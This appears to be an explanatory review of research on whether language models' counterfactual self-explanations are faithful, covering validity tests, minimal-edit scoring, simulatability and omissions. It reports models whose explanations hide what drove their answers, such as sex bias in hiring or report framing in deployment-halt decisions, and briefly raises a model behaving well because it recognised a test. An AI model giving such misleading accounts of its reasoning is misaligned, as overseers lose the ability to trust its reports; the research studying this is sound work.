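An ordinary generator tests each candidate on the model and keeps only those that change its output as intended, so every counterfactual it returns is valid. A language model that writes a counterfactual about itself without testing it is predicting its own behaviour, and the prediction can be wrong. Checking the counterfactual's validity therefore shows whether the model predicted its behaviour correctly.

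Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, used counterfactuals in a self-consistency check. A model answered a question about a text, then edited the text so that its answer would change. The researchers gave the edited text to the same model to see whether its answer did change. The results varied with the model, the task and the type of explanation, and they concluded that people should not trust self-explanations in general.

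The last step, in which the model answers its own revised input, needs a new conversation. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) showed this in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, using seven open models and six datasets. In one example, a Llama model correctly answered 16 to a school arithmetic problem about the weight of a parcel. When they told it to revise the problem so that the answer would be 25, it raised the starting weight from two pounds to three. The correct answer to the revised problem is 22, but in a new conversation the model answered 26.

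On these arithmetic problems, the models gave their own target answers between 0 and 13 per cent of the time in a new conversation. When the earlier conversation was still in context, the range was 17 to 86 per cent, and one model went from 0 to 86. The earlier conversation contained the target number, so a model could repeat it without solving the problem. The models did much better on film reviews, where six of the seven changed their verdict on a review's sentiment at least 84 per cent of the time, even in a new conversation.

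### Scoring the smallest edit

A model can pass the self-consistency check with a needlessly large edit. For example, it can change its prediction that someone earns less than $50,000 by turning that person into a 50-year-old with a doctorate. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures the size of the edit as well as its success.

In their simplest task, a profile gives only a person's age, from 17 to 96, and one of 24 levels of education. They had each model judge all 1,920 possible profiles, which gave them a complete map of its decisions. They then told the model to revise each profile so that its verdict would change, and looked up the revised profile on the map. They compared profiles by Gower distance, which here is

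d = ½ × (difference in age ÷ 79 + difference in education level ÷ 23)

Suppose a model judges that a 30-year-old with a high-school diploma earns less than $50,000. According to the map, the nearest profile with the opposite verdict is a 30-year-old with a bachelor's degree, five levels higher. The smallest edit that works therefore has a distance of ½ × 5/23 ≈ 0.109. Here are three edits the model might propose:

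| Proposed edit | Distance | Valid? | Excess distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 45, master's degree | 0.225 | Yes | 0.117 |
| Aged 30, bachelor's degree | 0.109 | Yes | 0 |
| Aged 32, associate's degree | 0.100 | No | Not counted |

Excess distance is how much larger an edit is than the smallest edit that works. The third edit is smaller than that, so it must be invalid.

Mayne and colleagues tried two prompts. One asked for a revision that would change the verdict, and the other asked for the smallest such revision and explained how to calculate the distance. These are the results for income:

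| Model | Valid, any revision | Excess distance | Valid, smallest revision | Excess distance | Found the smallest valid edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 99% | 0.15 | 50% | 0.02 | 32% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 0.14 | 15% | 0.03 | 9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 89% | 0.11 | 11% | 0.01 | 4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 93% | 0.06 | 10% | 0.01 | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100% | 0.11 | 67% | 0.02 | 21% |
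| GPT-4.1 | 99% | 0.15 | 52% | 0.03 | 31% |
| o3 | 100% | 0.16 | 50% | 0.02 | 26% |

The last column is for the second prompt. With the first prompt, the models' edits nearly always changed their verdict but were much larger than necessary, while most edits with the second prompt were too small to change it. The low excess distances for the second prompt make the models look better than they are, because they cover only valid edits, and a small edit is valid mainly when the original profile is already close to the boundary.

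The models did worse on two tasks with four features each. When they were told to make the smallest possible revision, no model produced valid counterfactuals more than 41 per cent of the time for house prices or 34 per cent for heart disease. Without that instruction, o3's counterfactuals were always valid but often trivial. When it had to change its answer about a house to more than $1.5 million, it proposed the largest house the task allowed 46 per cent of the time.

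The models seem to fail because they don't predict their own verdicts. None of 30 samples of DeepSeek-R1 70B's written reasoning considered how the model itself would judge the revised house, and many referred to the decision boundary of some other model. Instructing it to predict its own verdict raised validity only from 21 to 23 per cent. Unstable verdicts don't explain the failures, since 91 per cent of Llama's invalid edits stayed invalid under all 50 rewordings of the income question. Poor arithmetic doesn't explain them either, at least for the reasoning models, which picked the nearest of four houses at least 98 per cent of the time.

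### Larger models

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families on film reviews and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. They define faithfulness as the share of edits that change the model's answer, which is the same measure as validity. This share rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. In the main table of Dehghanighobadi and colleagues, the larger model of a family did better in 12 of 18 comparisons, although they state that smaller models tended to do better.

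Increasing a model's size appears to help more with validity than with finding the smallest edit. Mayne and colleagues saw no clear relationship between a model's general ability and its results, and their most capable models already produced valid counterfactuals almost every time when any edit was allowed.

Kalyvas and colleagues also tried a prompt that told the model to name the words behind its answer and then change them. The resulting edits were smaller and fell more often on words that people had marked as evidence, so they looked more plausible. But they changed the model's answer less often, so they were less faithful.

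### Whether an explanation helps predict the model

Language models usually explain their answers in ordinary sentences, which researchers cannot test by making a single edit. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) introduced a test for these explanations called counterfactual simulatability. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. Researchers then ask the model whether penguins can fly and check whether its answer matches the reader's prediction.

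Precision here means the share of predictions that were correct. For yes-or-no questions, it was about 77 per cent for GPT-3.5's explanations and 81 to 84 per cent for GPT-4's. Precision had almost no correlation with how plausible people found the explanations (0.01, compared with 0.39 between raters). Training a model to give explanations that people like may therefore do little to make its behaviour easier to predict.

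Precision alone can be misleading, because a reader might have predicted the answer without the explanation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) therefore tests readers, both people and language models, before and after they see it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, express the improvement as a share of the largest possible improvement:

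gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise a reader's accuracy from 80 to 86 per cent, the gain is 0.06/0.20, or 30 per cent.

They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Five language models, including some of the 18, acted as readers. For most of the tasks, the new inputs were real records that differed from the original in at most two features, which avoids many of the implausible cases that automatic editing can create. Every model's explanations helped, and the gains ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. The average gain was 43 per cent on diabetes and 6 per cent on moral dilemmas.

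Some explanations made predictions worse. For 6 to 15 per cent of the new inputs, depending on the model, the explanation led all five readers to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men despite that explanation.

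To test whether a model has special knowledge of itself, the researchers replaced its explanations with explanations from another model that had given the same answer. The gain fell by only two to four percentage points, so at least 88 per cent of the benefit came from information that another model could supply. The remaining difference was consistent across all five model families, which is some evidence of self-knowledge.

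Using language models as readers creates another difficulty. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) found that the reader can often ignore the explanation and do the task itself. The tests were balanced so that the model under study was wrong half the time. A reader that always gave the correct answer would therefore score 50 per cent, but readers with no explanations or examples scored above 70 per cent on several datasets, so they must have made many of the same mistakes as the model. Hiding the class names stopped this shortcut, but then the best-scoring "explanation" merely revealed the hidden name.

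### What explanations leave out

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) compared what changes a model's answer with what its explanations mention. They had GPT-3.5 choose the better-qualified of two candidates for a nursing job, and it preferred the woman 74 per cent of the time. When they swapped the candidates' sexes and changed nothing else, it preferred the other candidate, now the woman, 70 per cent of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and character, but never sex.

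For each fact in a question, one study measured how much changing or removing it shifted the model's answers, and how often the model's explanations implied that it mattered. The faithfulness score is the correlation between these two measures. On questions about social bias, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On medical questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30 and GPT-4o 0.34. Each set had only 30 questions, so the uncertainty is too large to rank the models reliably.

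A correlation can also hide omissions. If three facts have effects of 0.6, 0.3 and 0, and the explanations mention them 6, 3 and 0 per cent of the time, the correlation is perfect even though the explanations rarely mention the facts that have an effect. The researchers' breakdown by type of fact is more informative. It shows, for example, that the GPT models often declined to choose between two people because the question mentioned their wealth, but said only that the question was ambiguous.

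Newer models' explanations still omit some of what influenced their decisions. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) tested GPT-5.5, o3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 on decisions such as whether to halt a deployment. Changing how a report framed its findings reversed between half and four-fifths of a selected set of decisions, but the models acknowledged the framing in only 20 to 68 per cent of cases. They mentioned changed numbers more often, although the paper notes that numbers are also easier to name.

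### What a correct prediction shows

If a model's own counterfactual fails in a new conversation, the model's claim about its behaviour is false. One failure may be due to chance, since a language model can give different answers to the same question. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) therefore warns against treating a single run as conclusive.

A successful edit is harder to interpret. Suppose the income model predicts that a bachelor's degree would change its answer, because better-educated people earn more, and the edit does change it. The model predicted its output correctly, but its stated reason may still be wrong, since the edit would also work if the model merely reacted to the word "bachelor's". *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) also distinguishes whether an explanation discloses what drives an answer from whether the answer depends on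 the written reasoning. An explanation that passes the first test may still fail the second.

Another model can also predict a model's behaviour accurately. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change their behaviour. The models improved a great deal, but only to about the level of Claude Opus 4.8, which had read the same conversations. They then trained two small models on data about themselves and about each other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as that model predicted its own, so the training had not relied on privileged access to a model's own workings. This may not hold for larger models, and it contrasts with the small advantage for self-prediction that Mayne and colleagues (2026) found.

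The more edits an explanation predicts correctly, the stronger the evidence that it gives the model's actual reason. If the income model reacts only to the word "bachelor's", its answer should not change for someone who "graduated after four years at university", but it might change for an unmarried man described as a bachelor. An explanation based on education makes the opposite predictions. Even edits chosen at random help. If two possible reasons lead to different answers on one edit in ten, the chance that none of 20 edits distinguishes them is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. With 50 edits it is about 0.5 per cent.

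Karvonen and colleagues give a real example of this process. The model Gemma 3 misread a line of code and got the range of a random-number function wrong in 26 of 30 attempts. When they renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake only once in 30 attempts. This showed that the names mattered, but it didn't explain why. Other names that suggested a range, such as "upper" and "lower", also caused the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" did not. The model seems to have inferred the range from the meaning of the names rather than from the arithmetic.

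The researchers explicitly treat such an explanation as a claim about the model's behaviour, not its internal computation. Edits alone cannot reveal that computation, since different computations can give identical answers. Nobody can try every input, so an explanation that has passed many tests may still fail the next one. Some questions are also hard to test by editing a prompt. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of whether a model behaved well because it had silently recognised that it was being tested.
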